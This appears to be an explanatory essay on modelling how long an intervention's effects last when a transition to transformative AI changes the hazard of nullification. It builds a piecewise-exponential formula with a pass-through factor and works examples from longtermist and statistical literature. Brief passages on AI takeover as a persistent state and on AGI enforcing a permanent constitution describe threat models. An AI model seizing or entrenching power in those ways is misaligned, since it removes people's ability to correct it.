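# Modelling how long an intervention's effects last when AI changes the rate at which effects are nullified

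## Nullifying events, attractor states and the arrival of AI

Charities, governments and researchers often act in the hope of changing the world for a long time. For example, a campaigner might want a ban on battery cages to stand for generations, and a biosecurity researcher might want to prevent a pandemic from which civilisation might not recover. How much good such an action does depends heavily on how long its effects last. Modellers usually estimate this from how often events occur that would wipe those effects out. Most of this modelling belongs to the literature on longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions might affect the far future.

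Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, makes it harder to estimate how long an intervention's effects will last. If the transition to such AI is twenty years away, the later value of a reform or safety measure achieved today depends on whether it survives the transition and how long it lasts afterwards. One careful person might expect the world to keep changing about as much as it does now, so that a surviving reform lasts perhaps another century, while another expects upheavals to become so rare that it lasts a hundred million years. Even if they agree about the reform, its chances of success and the date of the transition, the values they put on its later effects can differ by a factor of a million.

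### Hazard rates and exponential survival

The hazard rate of an event is the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. Take a law that faces a hazard of repeal of 1% a year (an invented figure, chosen for easy arithmetic). The chance that the law gets through one year is about 99%, the chance that it gets through two is about 99% of 99%, and so on. To make this exact, write r for the yearly rate and cut each year into n short pieces. The law survives each piece with probability 1 − r/n, and survives t years with probability (1 − r/n) multiplied by itself nt times. As the pieces shrink, that product approaches e^(−rt), where e is the constant 2.718. This is exponential survival, and at r = 0.01 it gives:

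| Years from now | Chance that the law still stands |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90.5% |
| 100 | 36.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.0045%, or about 1 in 22,000 |

At a constant hazard of 1% per year, an effect has about a 90% chance of lasting a decade but almost no chance of lasting a millennium. A constant hazard also implies that a law that has stood for three centuries is as likely to be nullified next year as one passed yesterday. Real laws probably do not behave like that, which is one reason to treat a constant hazard as an approximation.

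The average waiting time until the event is 1/r, which is 100 years if r is 1% a year and 100 million years if r is one in a hundred million a year. If the law does one unit of good for every year it makes a difference, it does an average of 100 units in total in the first case and 100 million in the second. The millionfold disagreement therefore follows from two different guesses at r, without any unusual assumption about how much good the law does each year. Nobody has a long record of life after the transition that could be used to correct either guess.

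### Persistent differences and the events that end them

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney applies exponential survival to attempts to improve the far future. He focuses on what he calls persistent-difference strategies, in which someone acts to bring about a state of the world, S, that is better in expectation than its absence, ¬S, when ¬S would otherwise have come about. The strategy then depends on the world staying in S when it would otherwise have stayed in ¬S.

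The value of such a plan depends on four factors. Importance is how much better S is than ¬S at a given time. Tractability is how far anyone can raise the probability of S. Persistence means that S, once reached, has a low chance per unit of time of giving way to ¬S. Complement persistence means that ¬S is similarly unlikely to give way to S, so if the action had failed, the world would have been slow to reach S by some other route. Tarsney focuses on persistence and complement persistence for two reasons. First, naive estimates of the value of preventing human extinction exceed any near-term benefit by many orders of magnitude, and doubts about importance or tractability can hardly reduce them that much. Second, such doubts would also count against ordinary charity, whereas doubts about persistence count specifically against projects that aim at the far future.

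Complement persistence is easy to forget. If a town bans smoking in restaurants and parliament bans it everywhere three years later, the ban may last a century, but the town's campaigners are responsible for only three years of it. In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) account for this with contingency, the share of a feature's duration that depends on the action. Here persistence is 100 years and contingency is 0.03. Multiplying both by significance, the average value per year of the extra time, credits the campaign with three years of clean air.

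Tarsney represents both kinds of failure as "exogenous nullifying events". After a nullifying event, the world is in the same state whether or not the earlier intervention succeeded. A negative nullifying event puts the world into ¬S, as when a new town council repeals the smoking ban. A positive nullifying event puts the world into S without any help from the intervention, as when parliament passes its own ban. Both events end the campaign's effect, and "positive" refers only to the state in which the world ends up.

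The same two kinds of event can happen at the largest scale. In a 2022 critique of Tarsney's draft, written for an exercise in finding faults with influential research, Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry imagine a donor called Larry who has paid to reduce the risk of nuclear war. In one future, Larry's donation succeeds but an asteroid destroys civilisation anyway. In another, humans die out and a different intelligent species evolves and builds a civilisation. In both cases, Larry's donation then stops making a difference.

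A nullifying event is "exogenous" here if it is probabilistically independent of the choice under evaluation. Funding Larry's project, for example, makes the asteroid neither more nor less likely. An exogenous event can still come from within the civilisation it strikes, and Tarsney includes self-destructive wars.

The nullification rate is the expected number of nullifying events of both kinds per year, so the two hazards add. Suppose a law has a 0.2% yearly chance of repeal when it is in force and a 0.8% yearly chance of passing when it is not. After 100 years, the law is in force with probability 87.4% if the original campaign won and 50.6% if it lost. The gap is 36.8 percentage points, which is what remains after a century at a nullification rate of 1%. Most of the erosion comes from the chance that the law passes later even if the campaign loses. An analyst who considered only how often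 such laws are repealed would put the rate at 0.2% and overestimate the campaign's lasting effect fivefold.

In Tarsney's equations, the factor e^(−rt) is the probability that no nullifying event has happened by time t. It multiplies the value of being in S rather than ¬S at that time. In the version where humanity never leaves the Solar System, lowering r from one in a hundred to one in a hundred million raises the result about a millionfold.

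Friedman and colleagues point out that effects can also fade gradually, which the scheme leaves aside. Larry might have taught a generation of leaders to defuse crises, and the lesson might fade as they retire, with no event to mark the loss. Friedman and colleagues think this differs in kind from a nullifying event, and that Tarsney's way of estimating r misses it. They are right about the estimate, but the formula can roughly account for fading, because a difference that shrinks by 1% a year has the same expected size at each date as one that faces a 1% yearly chance of sudden erasure. The nullification rate for a reform of habits or values should therefore include the rate of fading as well as the rate of nullifying events.

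### Attractor states

In the 2019 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use the name "washing-out hypothesis" for the view that people cannot influence anything with a nullification rate low enough to matter on a scale of millennia. On this view, the expected effects of an action shrink so fast over time that the near-term effects dominate the total. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as the most serious objection to strong longtermism. They accept that the hypothesis holds for trivial choices, but deny that it holds for someone who deliberately looks for effects that will last.

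Their answer relies on attractor states, which the world tends to enter and is then unlikely to leave. Greaves and MacAskill picture all the conditions the world could be in at a single moment as a space, and history as a path through it. An attractor is a region where the path, once inside, tends to stay for an extremely long time. Suppose there are two such regions, one much better than the other, and the world is in neither but will probably settle into one of them before long. An action that makes the world more likely to enter the better region then has effects that do not wash out quickly. In terms of rates, this case has both persistence and complement persistence, because the world would be slow to leave whichever region it entered. In revising *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) changed the term to "persistent state" and defined it by the expected time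 the world remains there.

Extinction is their clearest example. A world government is another. States have usually changed their institutions because of rivalry with other states or revolt at home. A world government would have no rivals, and with surveillance and AI-controlled police it might have no revolts. Advanced AI is a third candidate. Hardware wears out, but the code that determines an AI system's goals can be copied indefinitely. If such a system held power, humans would probably find its goals extremely hard to change, but people can still influence those goals before anyone builds it. The 2021 version distinguishes a takeover by the AI itself from an authoritarian leader using AI to entrench an ideology and eventually handing control to a successor system with the same aims.

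For the world-government case in their 2019 paper, Greaves and MacAskill suppose a 1% chance of a world government within a century. They also suppose that $1 billion of grants would raise well-being under it by 0.1%, with a 0.1% chance that the improvement lasts until the end of civilisation. With a quadrillion future lives at stake, donating $10,000 would do as much good as saving 100 lives, while the same sum spent on malaria nets would save about three. This result depends on the supposed 0.1% chance that the improvement lasts. If the true chance were a hundred times lower, malaria nets would do more good.

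Even the loss from human extinction may be less permanent than it looks. Greaves and MacAskill call the chance of humanity re-evolving minuscule, but a total view of value also has to count non-human civilisations. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI may change the world, puts the chance above 50% that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals did not. It also gives a chance of around 50% that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos if nothing on Earth did. Both figures are one author's guesses. If the replacements were as good as humanity in expectation, preventing extinction would be worth something like 75% less than it first appears. However, a 50% chance of replacement spread evenly over 500 million years is only about 1.4 in a billion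 per year, which would barely change a calculation that covered a million years.

### How one transition can both erase and preserve

If the causes of historical change are about to disappear, the passing of earlier empires and moral codes is poor evidence that whatever people establish today will also pass. Forethought illustrates this with two physical comparisons. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, then settles in one slot. A ball rolling over hilly ground may change direction many times and still come to rest in a valley.

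The essay suggests that two causes of nullification may disappear. The first is that people die and cannot fix the values of their successors, which has limited their power over the future. Digital minds would not age, and their makers could choose their preferences. The second is that plans fail because of surprises, such as new technology, rebellion at home or interference from abroad. A society that had discovered nearly everything would face no more technological shocks, and it would have little to fear from outsiders if it were the single dominant power or if defence were far easier than attack.

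The essay describes how a dominant power could make a constitution last after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. It describes four steps, each of which removes a familiar way that constitutions have decayed. The power would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would give that AGI control over enforcement, for instance by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution. It would store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident destroys them all. And because the working systems will learn and drift, it would periodically reload the original copy to check them against it.

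The transition also threatens whatever came before it, because whoever can write and enforce a lasting constitution can also discard the old one, along with the animal-welfare statutes and arms-control treaties that earlier campaigners won. Other differences may vanish because the problem a reform addressed has disappeared. If cheap substitutes end animal farming, a ban on battery cages no longer matters, and the transition has acted as a positive nullifying event. But the ban might also have helped establish a norm about animals that entered the new constitution or the values of the systems that enforce it. A difference that survives in this way is likely to last, because very little changes after the transition. The transition might erase ninety of a hundred reforms and make the other ten nearly permanent.

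According to the essay, the relevant changes will probably arrive within years or decades, because AGI would speed up the development of every other technology. The world might therefore go "quite suddenly" from an open future to a settled course. If the nullification rate instead declined slowly over ten thousand years, later generations would have many more chances to undo what earlier ones had done.

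None of this is certain, and the essay estimates that events this century will remove only about a third of the variance in how good the future turns out to be. Friedman and colleagues make a related claim, which they label as a claim and do not argue for at length, that a civilisation with aligned superintelligent AI would suffer fewer extinction events and so have a lower nullification rate. They add that some AI disasters would leave the universe in a very persistent bad state. If both claims are right, the good and bad outcomes are both hard to leave, and work that shifts the odds between them has both persistence and complement persistence, though this does not show that a ban on battery cages has either.

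### Why a single constant rate does not fit

Suppose an intervention's effect has a 1% chance of being nullified each year for the next twenty years, a 10% chance of surviving the AI transition that follows, and a one-in-a-million chance of being nullified each year after that. The chance that the effect still exists is 82% just before the transition, 8.2% just after it, and still about 8.2% a thousand years from now.

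No single constant rate reproduces this. A rate of 12.5% a year gives the right probability just after the transition, but it implies a chance of less than 1 in 10^54 that the difference lasts to year 1,000. Anyone who uses it will conclude that nothing done before the transition has any long-run value. A rate of 0.25% a year gives the right probability at year 1,000, but it misses most of the transition's effect, implying a 95% chance that the difference survives the transition when the true figure is 8.2%.

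Tarsney uses a constant rate, but the model starts 1,000 years from now, in the year 3022. The boundary marks the point beyond which people can foresee broad trends but not particular events. Tarsney defends the constant rate partly as a simplification and partly as a way to test longtermism on assumptions unfavourable to it. Many longtermists accept the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives. Tarsney finds this plausible but speculative. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but much less from engineered pathogens or hostile AI. The dangers that most worry people today were also mostly unimaginable a century ago, so new ones may replace any that subside.

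Tarsney's last argument is that even if a time of perils exists, it will probably be over by 3022, and the rate of nullifying events may well be steady from then on. Elliott Thornley's *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, also concludes that a constant rate in the far future is compatible with a falling risk in the near future. That is correct, but it also means the model cannot help with a transition in the next few decades, which would happen before the model starts applying its rate.

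In their 2022 critique, Friedman and colleagues attack this point through a dialogue between Larry and a sceptic named Sandy, who is astonished to learn that "the intervention persists for 1,000 years *before* we start dealing with persistence". Sandy doubts that anyone can foresee the effects of an action ten years ahead. From that point of view, a model that starts by granting a thousand years assumes most of what was in dispute.

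This is a little unfair to Tarsney's equations, which include a quantity p, the amount by which the intervention changes the probability of being in S at the 1,000-year mark. If the effect of a grant fades after fifty years, p is smaller, so the model does not strictly assume that anything lasts. But Tarsney's estimate of p includes neither a nullification rate nor a date for the arrival of AI. The paper supposes that humanity, by devoting all its labour to survival for a thousand years, could raise its chance of surviving that long by at least one percentage point. A grant of $1 million buys about 20,000 of the 10^16 hours of work available over that time, or two trillionths, so p is 2 × 10^(−14). Tarsney considers this lower bound far too pessimistic, and it may well be for work on extinction. A reader who thinks that the transition to AI will erase nine differences in ten can account for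 that only by reducing p by hand. Friedman and colleagues considered adjusting p to address their worry but found the added complexity hard to justify.

They asked instead for a version without the waiting period, in which the nullification rate would account for persistence from the start. Tarsney kept the thousand-year boundary in the version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* published in *Synthese*, though he listed "plausible forms of time-dependence" in the rate as future work. The two requests are connected because a model that starts today covers the transition, and the rate has to change when the transition arrives.

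## Writing down a model with two rates and a jump

A model that covers the transition has to describe how fast an effect fades before it, how much of the effect survives it, and how fast what remains fades afterwards. No published model appears to do all of this for interventions in general, but work on human extinction and life expectancy contains most of the parts, which can be combined with a little calculus. The inputs in the examples are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, except where a named author supplies them.

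### Two states and one rate of decay

The model starts with a world in one of two states, good or bad. In the good state a ban on battery cages is in force, and in the bad state it is not. Each year, a ban in force has a chance α of being repealed, and if there is no ban, one has a chance β of passing.

Write g for the chance that the ban is in force at time t if the original campaign won, and f for the same chance if it lost. At every moment g loses probability through repeal, at rate α, and gains it through later passage, at rate β:

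rate of change of g = −α·g + β·(1 − g)

The same equation holds for f, because the ban's prospects depend only on whether it is in force now:

rate of change of f = −α·f + β·(1 − f)

Subtract the second line from the first. The constant β appears in both and cancels, which leaves

rate of change of (g − f) = −(α + β)·(g − f)

The gap shrinks in proportion to its own size, so it decays exponentially. It starts at 1, since g is 1 and f is 0 on the day the campaign ends, so after t years it is e^(−(α+β)t). The pre-transition nullification rate, r0, is therefore α + β.

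This is why both of Tarsney's kinds of nullifying event count towards one rate. Repeal makes the history in which the campaign won match the one in which it lost, and later passage makes the history in which it lost match the one in which it won. Either way, the two histories have the same prospects from then on.

With α at 0.2% and β at 0.8%, as for the law in the earlier example, the probability that the ban is in force after ten years is 98.1% if the campaign won and 7.6% if it lost. Over time, both probabilities approach β/(α + β), which is 80%.

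Few campaigns settle the outcome alone. If a campaign raises the chance of a ban from 30% to 40%, its expected value is 0.1 times the ban's value. Tarsney calls this multiplier p and notes that it can be negative. The calculations that follow set p to 1 to give the value of a success, and multiplying the final answer by a campaign's actual p gives that campaign's expected value.

Two states describe most reforms only crudely. A ban with patchy enforcement might need four or five, and the gap would then usually be a mixture of exponentials fading at different speeds. A single rate is still a fair approximation if one of those exponentials makes up most of the gap over the period that matters.

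### The transition as a jump

At time T the transition happens and the world moves into one of two new states, a good attractor or a bad one. Let a be the chance that it enters the good attractor if the intervention succeeded and its effect still holds just before T. Let b be the same chance if the world is in the bad state just before T.

The world reaches the good attractor with probability g·a + (1 − g)·b if the campaign won and f·a + (1 − f)·b if it lost. These differ by (g − f)·(a − b), so the transition multiplies the remaining gap by a − b, which is the pass-through, q. Suppose the transition comes after ten years, with a at 55% and b at 50%. The chance of the good attractor is then 54.9% if the campaign won and 50.4% if it lost, so the transition has shrunk the gap from 90.5 percentage points to 4.5.

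Defining a and b by the state of the world just before the transition avoids double-counting the fading of the first ten years. An estimate of how much a victory today changes the chance of the good attractor already includes that fading, so multiplying it by e^(−r0T) would apply the fading a second time.

The pass-through does not depend on how likely a good outcome is overall. One advocate might expect AI to make animal farming obsolete almost whatever happens, and put a at 95% and b at 90%. Another might expect it to entrench factory farming, and put a at 5% and b at 0%. Both should use a q of 0.05. As long as the ban never turns a good outcome into a bad one, the transition erases its effect with probability (1 − a) + b. The first term is the chance that things go badly despite the ban, and the second is the chance that they would have gone well without it. Both advocates get a 95% chance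 of erasure, the optimist from 5% + 90% and the pessimist from 95% + 0%. The two kinds of nullification therefore add up at the jump, as α and β do in ordinary years.

Anders Sandberg, in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, models the same kind of jump in humanity's chance of survival. He treats a risky transition as an impulse of hazard, a burst so short and intense that it multiplies the chance of survival by some weight at a single moment. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, a constant hazard gives a straight line sloping down, and a transition shifts the line down. The curve for the cage ban would slope gently down for ten years, drop to a twentieth of its value, and then run nearly flat if the post-transition rate is very low.

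A real transition might take several years. Spreading a pass-through of 0.05 over five years means a nullification rate of about 0.6 a year. Compared with an instant jump at the start, the gradual transition adds less than two years' worth of value, which hardly matters if the surviving effect lasts for millennia.

A burst of hazard can shrink the gap to zero but never reverse it, whereas the difference a − b can be negative, and sometimes should be. Suppose that the people who draft the rules of the post-transition world find a cage ban already in law, consider the question of hens settled, and make that modest standard permanent. Without the ban, they might have thought about animals afresh and ended animal farming altogether. If a is 30% and b is 35%, q is −0.05, so the ban does good until the transition and harm in expectation afterwards.

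After the jump, the two new states have their own exit rates, which again add up to a single rate, r1. The transition acts as an attractor when r1 is near zero, which requires both new states to be hard to leave. Suppose the good state is permanent but the bad one changes to it at a rate of 1% a year. Then r1 is 1% a year, and the campaign's effect lasts a century on average, even though the world never leaves the good state once it gets there.

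Both q and r1 can be low, so one transition can erase most earlier effects and preserve the rest. In its reply to the objection that effects wash out, Forethought says effects must be both path-dependent and extremely persistent. A path-dependent effect has a q well away from zero and an extremely persistent one has a low r1, but meeting one requirement is no evidence of meeting the other.

### Adding up the value

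Before the transition, the difference is worth v0 in each year that it lasts, and it lasts until time t with probability e^(−r0t). Its expected value from now until T is therefore v0·(1 − e^(−r0T))/r0. If v0 is 1, r0 is 1% and T is ten years, this is 9.5, slightly less than ten because the difference may vanish before then.

A share e^(−r0T) of the original difference reaches the transition, and q of that gets through. What remains is worth v1 a year and fades at r1, so it lasts 1/r1 years on average. The total value is

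V = v0·(1 − e^(−r0T))/r0 + e^(−r0T)·q·v1/r1

If the transition changes nothing (q = 1, r1 = r0 and v1 = v0), the formula reduces to v0/r0. This is Tarsney's steady-state model for a humanity confined to the Solar System, without his end date. The formula also gives v0/r0 if the transition never happens, and it gives q·v1/r1 if the transition happens immediately.

The formula assumes that the post-transition era lasts for ever. Tarsney stops his steady-state sum after 500 million years, an early estimate of when the brightening Sun might make Earth uninhabitable. A limit of H years after the transition can be imposed by replacing 1/r1 with (1 − e^(−r1H))/r1. If H is 500 million years, the limit makes no visible difference when r1 is one in a million, but it removes about 60% of the later value when r1 is one in a billion. It also keeps the answer finite when r1 is zero. The formula also assumes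 that r1 is known and v1 is constant, although the same difference might be worth more every century to a civilisation spreading through space.

A published calculation can be used to check the arithmetic. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán considers a world where the yearly extinction risk is 0.2229% for a hundred years (a one-in-five chance of extinction within the century) and 0.01% after that. Counting each year of survival as one unit and stopping after 10,000 years, Muñoz Morán gets an expected total of about 5,117. The formula above, with q at 1 and H at 9,900, gives 5,118. The results differ slightly because Muñoz Morán adds up whole years, while the formula treats time as continuous.

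Only about 90 of those units come from the first century. Muñoz Morán then calculates that an action halving the risk for five years is worth 28.6 units. About 28 of these come after the first century, even though the action's direct effect ended 95 years earlier. The benefit lasts because survival persists and an extinct world cannot recover in this model, so β is zero. Muñoz Morán also models several alternating eras of high and low risk by multiplying their survival chances together. An analyst who expects two transitions could extend the formula above in the same way, by adding a second pass-through and a third rate.

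### An example with the transition ten years away

In this example, the transition arrives in ten years, r0 is 1%, q is 0.05, and v0 and v1 are both 1. Without the transition, the intervention would be worth 100 units. The table shows its value with the transition for five values of r1.

| Post-transition rate r1 | Average life of a surviving effect | Value before transition | Value after transition | Total |
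|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 100 years | 9.5 | 4.5 | 14 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 9.5 | 45 | 55 |
| 0.05% | 2,000 years | 9.5 | 90.5 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 9.5 | 452 | 462 |
| One in a million | 1 million years | 9.5 | 45,242 | about 45,000 |

In every row, the transition removes 95% of whatever effect has lasted until then. If effects are nullified at the same rate afterwards as they are now, the intervention loses 86% of the value it would have had without AI. If the rate falls to one in a million, the intervention is worth 450 times as much as it would have been without AI. An analyst who counted only the ten years before the transition would miss a third of the value in the first row and nearly all of it in the last.

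These are averages, and the later value rarely appears. If the intervention can only help, there is a 95.5% chance in every row that it makes no difference after the transition. The 45,000 units come entirely from the remaining 4.5%. With q at −0.05 and r1 at 0.01%, the total would be −443, because a decade of benefit comes with a small chance of very long-lasting harm.

### When the transition raises the value

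The third row comes to exactly 100, and a small rearrangement of the formula explains why. Write s for e^(−r0T), the share of the original difference that lasts until the transition. Then

V = (1 − s)·v0/r0 + s·q·v1/r1

The total is a weighted average of two amounts. The first, v0/r0, is the intervention's value if there is never a transition. The second, q·v1/r1, is the value of a difference that still stands on the eve of one. Subtracting the no-transition value from both sides gives

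V − v0/r0 = s·(q·v1/r1 − v0/r0)

Since s is positive, the sign of the change depends only on the bracket. The transition raises the intervention's value only if q·v1/r1 exceeds v0/r0. When the yearly values are equal, r1 must be below q·r0. In the example, q is 5% and r0 is 1% a year, so r1 must be below 0.05% a year, which means that the surviving effects must last more than twenty times as long as effects last today. If the difference were worth ten times as much per year after the transition, the threshold would rise to 0.5%. If q is zero or negative, the transition can't raise the intervention's value, however low r1 is.

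The arrival date appears only in s. It therefore affects the size of the change and never its sign, as the example shows when T varies and the other inputs stay fixed:

| Years until the transition | Total at r1 = 1% | Total at r1 = 0.05% | Total at r1 = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 100 | 462 |
| 50 | 42 | 100 | 343 |
| 100 | 65 | 100 | 247 |
| 200 | 87 | 100 | 154 |
| Never | 100 | 100 | 100 |

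Someone who expects transformative AI in ten years and someone who expects it in a hundred will value the campaign differently. But if they share the other inputs, they will agree on whether AI makes the campaign more or less valuable. Sandberg reaches a related conclusion about extinction, that a risky transition that lowers the ongoing risk is better early than late, as long as bringing it forward does not make it more dangerous.

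That proviso matters here too, because the result assumes that q, r1 and v1 are the same whenever the transition comes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) drops an assumption of this kind in a model of the same form. He asks when people alive today should want AI far more capable than humans to arrive, counting only their own remaining years of life. The yearly death rate takes the place of the nullification rate, and the chance that the arrival does not kill everyone takes the place of q. The death rate is 1 in 40 before the arrival and 1 in 1,400 afterwards, roughly the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries today.

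Bostrom first compares launching such an AI immediately with never launching it. An immediate launch raises life expectancy if the chance of surviving it, multiplied by 1,400 years, exceeds 40 years, which is true for any risk of universal death below about 97%. With weights for the quality of life before and after the launch, the condition has exactly the form of the break-even condition above. It is similarly sensitive to the later rate. If life expectancy after the launch were 60 years instead of 1,400, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

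Bostrom then lets the risk fall as safety research advances, so that q depends on the date. In an extreme case, the risk is 99% today and falls by a tenth of its value each year. Launching now would cut life expectancy from 40 years to 14, while launching a year from now, at a risk of 89%, would raise it to about 150, so the arrival date changes the sign of the effect as well as its size. By Bostrom's formula, the best launch date is roughly sixteen years away.

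An intervention's q can also depend on when the transition comes. Campaigners with thirty years before the transition might get their norm into constitutions, school curricula and the rules that AI developers follow, which would raise q. A reform that depends on one generation's enthusiasm might have a higher q if the transition came soon. An analyst who expects either effect should write q as a function of T and check the break-even condition at each date.

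### When the date itself is uncertain

Nobody knows T, so we have to average the formula over possible dates. The simplest assumption is that the transition has a constant hazard rate, λ, which makes the average wait 1/λ.

Two things can now end the first stretch of an intervention's life: a nullifying event, at rate r0, or the transition, at rate λ. The stretch lasts 1/(λ + r0) years on average, and the transition is the event that ends it with probability λ/(λ + r0). Only in that case is there anything to pass through. The expected value is

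E[V] = v0/(λ + r0) + [λ/(λ + r0)]·q·v1/r1

Integrating the earlier formula over all dates, weighted by their probability, gives the same answer. If λ is 10% a year, the average wait is again ten years. With r1 at 0.01%, the result is then 464, compared with 462 when the date was fixed at ten years, so uncertainty about the date hardly matters with these values.

Uncertainty about when the transition will come matters much more for an effect that fades quickly compared with the expected wait. Suppose r0 is 10% a year and the average wait is fifty years. If the transition were certain to come in year fifty, less than 1% of the effect would last that long, and the intervention would be worth 13 units. With a constant yearly chance of 2%, the transition comes before the first nullifying event one time in six, and the intervention is worth 92 units. Almost all of the increase comes from cases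 where the transition happens early, while the effect still stands. A campaigner whose gains usually fade within a decade should therefore care more about the chance of an early transition than about the average forecast.

A constant yearly chance of transition is convenient but probably wrong, since most forecasters think the transition is more likely in some decades than in others. For any other forecast, the analyst averages e^(−r0T) over the possible transition dates, counting it as zero if the transition never happens, and uses the result as s in the weighted-average version of the formula. In the ten-year example with r1 at 0.01%, a 20% chance of no transition lowers the value from 462 to about 390. The break-even condition is the same as for a fixed date, because s stays above zero unless the transition is impossible.

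### Relatives in statistics

Without the jump, the model above is a piecewise-exponential model with two intervals, which means that the hazard is constant within each interval but can differ between them. Statisticians have worked with changing hazards for decades, mostly in medicine and engineering. Michael Friedman's *Piecewise Exponential Models for Survival Data with Covariates* (1982) fits piecewise-exponential models by maximum likelihood, choosing the rates that make the observed failures most probable.

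A change-point model has one rate up to some date and another afterwards, and the date may be unknown. *Asymptotic Score-Statistic Processes and Tests for Constant Hazard Against a Change-Point Alternative* (Matthews, Farewell and Pyke, 1985) develops tests of whether a failure rate is constant or changes once. Sertkaya and Sözer write the later failure rate as a multiple of the earlier one, and note that Matthews and Farewell had studied the same model with data on the treatment of leukaemia patients. *Piecewise constant hazard estimation with the fused lasso* (Rosenbaum, Beyersmann and Vogt, 2024) gives a procedure for estimating both the dates of the changes and the rates between them.

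In a Markov-switching model, the parameters depend on which of a few regimes is in force, and the regime changes at random. Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, gave economists a practical way to estimate such a model when they cannot observe the regime directly. When he applied the method to postwar US output, recessions showed up as recurring switches from positive to negative growth.

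Mandjes and Spreij (2016), in *Explicit computations for some Markov modulated counting processes*, apply switching to the hazard of a single event, such as a company defaulting on its debts. If the only possible switch is from r0 to r1, at a yearly rate λ, their survival formula leads to the average derived above with q equal to 1. Two of their assumptions don't hold for the AI transition. They assume that every regime can recur, but the transition happens only once. They also assume that a default can't happen at the moment the regime changes, but the arrival of transformative AI may change the rate and erase most earlier effects at the same time.

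The bigger difference from all these models is the lack of data. A leukaemia study can estimate both rates because it can follow many patients, some of whom relapse before the hazard changes and some after. There is only one world, and it has not yet gone through the transition. Historians can count how often governments repeal laws or how long moral reforms last, which helps estimate r0. But they have no observations of r1, so maximum likelihood can't estimate it, and no test can show whether the rate changes at T. The value of r1 therefore has to be chosen by argument, and in the ten-year example changing r1 alone moves the total from 14 to 45,000.

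## Estimating what survives until and through the transition

How much of an effect survives the transition depends on the pre-transition rate r0, the arrival time T and the pass-through q. Forecasters and historians can help estimate r0 and T. Estimates of q rest almost entirely on argument, even though q usually determines how much a reform is worth after the transition.

### The chance of leaving the current regime

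Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks whether speeding up science does more good than harm. Faster science should make people richer and healthier, but it could also make it possible sooner for a small group to engineer a deadly virus. That danger might begin in about fifteen years, while the benefits take much longer to arrive, so the answer depends on how far into the future we can count on those benefits.

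Clancy handles this with an "epistemic regime", a period in which past trends remain a useful guide to what a policy will do. The current regime would end if AI set off explosive economic growth, humanity died out, a nuclear war brought down civilisation, or the world changed so much that nobody could tell whether the policy was helping. In the main model, Clancy assumes that once the regime ends, people fare equally well on average whether or not science had gone faster. Later outcomes therefore drop out of the comparison, and a benefit t years away is weighted by the probability that the regime lasts t years. This is equivalent to setting q to zero for every way the regime could end, including the arrival of AI.

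Clancy estimates the yearly chance of an exit in two ways. One uses the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people debated long-run risks and revised their forecasts. About half were specialists and half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. Clancy takes each group's median probability of human extinction by 2100, excluding engineered pandemics, which the model treats separately. He then adds the median probability that world output will grow by more than 15% in at least one year, his proxy for transformative AI.

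| Group | Extinction by 2100, without engineered pandemics | Growth above 15% in some year by 2100 | Sum | Implied yearly chance of exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.9% | 2.75% | 3.65% | 0.05% |
| Specialists | 5.1% | 25% | 30.1% | 0.46% |

If catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity also count as exits, the specialists' figure rises to 0.7%. Clancy thinks the whole range is probably too low, because the forecasts stop at 2100 and leave out other ways for the regime to end. Some error also pushes the range up, since a year of 15% growth might be a short boom that transforms nothing.

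The other estimate adds up separate causes. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Clancy worked, had asked a panel for the chance of AGI by 2043, and the answers ran from about 10% to about 45%. Clancy settles on 1.6% a year, which gives 27.5% by 2043. Clancy then adds 0.08% a year for extinction risks other than AI, based on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, and 0.3% a year for a major economic break, because the economist Thomas Philippon found only one large break in the productivity trend since the industrial revolution, in the 1930s. The total is about 2% a year, which Clancy uses.

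Most of the discount on science comes from AI. Clancy estimates that a discovery takes 20 years to become a usable technology in a country like the United States and another 54 to reach the average person in the world. If the regime has a 2% chance of ending each year, it has a 22% chance of lasting those 74 years. Without the 1.6 percentage points for AI, the annual chance of it ending would be 0.38%, and it would have a 75% chance of lasting that long.

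### Counting AI only once

Using Clancy's 2% for r0 in a model that already includes a transition would count the chance that AI erases the effect twice, once in r0 and again in q. If the transition has a constant yearly chance of 1.6%, it arrives before any nullifying event 81% of the time with r0 at 0.38%, but only 44% of the time with r0 at 2%. The higher rate therefore cuts the value after the transition by nearly half.

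The same problem arises with the discount rates that charity evaluators use. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* argues that GiveWell, which ranks charities by cost-effectiveness, makes too little allowance for transformative AI in its 4% discount rate. Raising the rate to 5% would cut the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming charities by 19%, and raising it to 7% would cut it by 45–46%. Whatever its value, a rate that includes AI's arrival can't be used as r0 alongside a separate q.

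Including AI in the discount rate is consistent if q is zero. The formula for an uncertain date then loses its second term and becomes v0/(λ + r0), the same result as a constant discount rate of λ + r0. With Clancy's numbers and a yearly value of 1, this is about 50 units. So the analyst can either use a single rate that includes AI and stop counting at the transition, or take AI out of the rate and estimate q.

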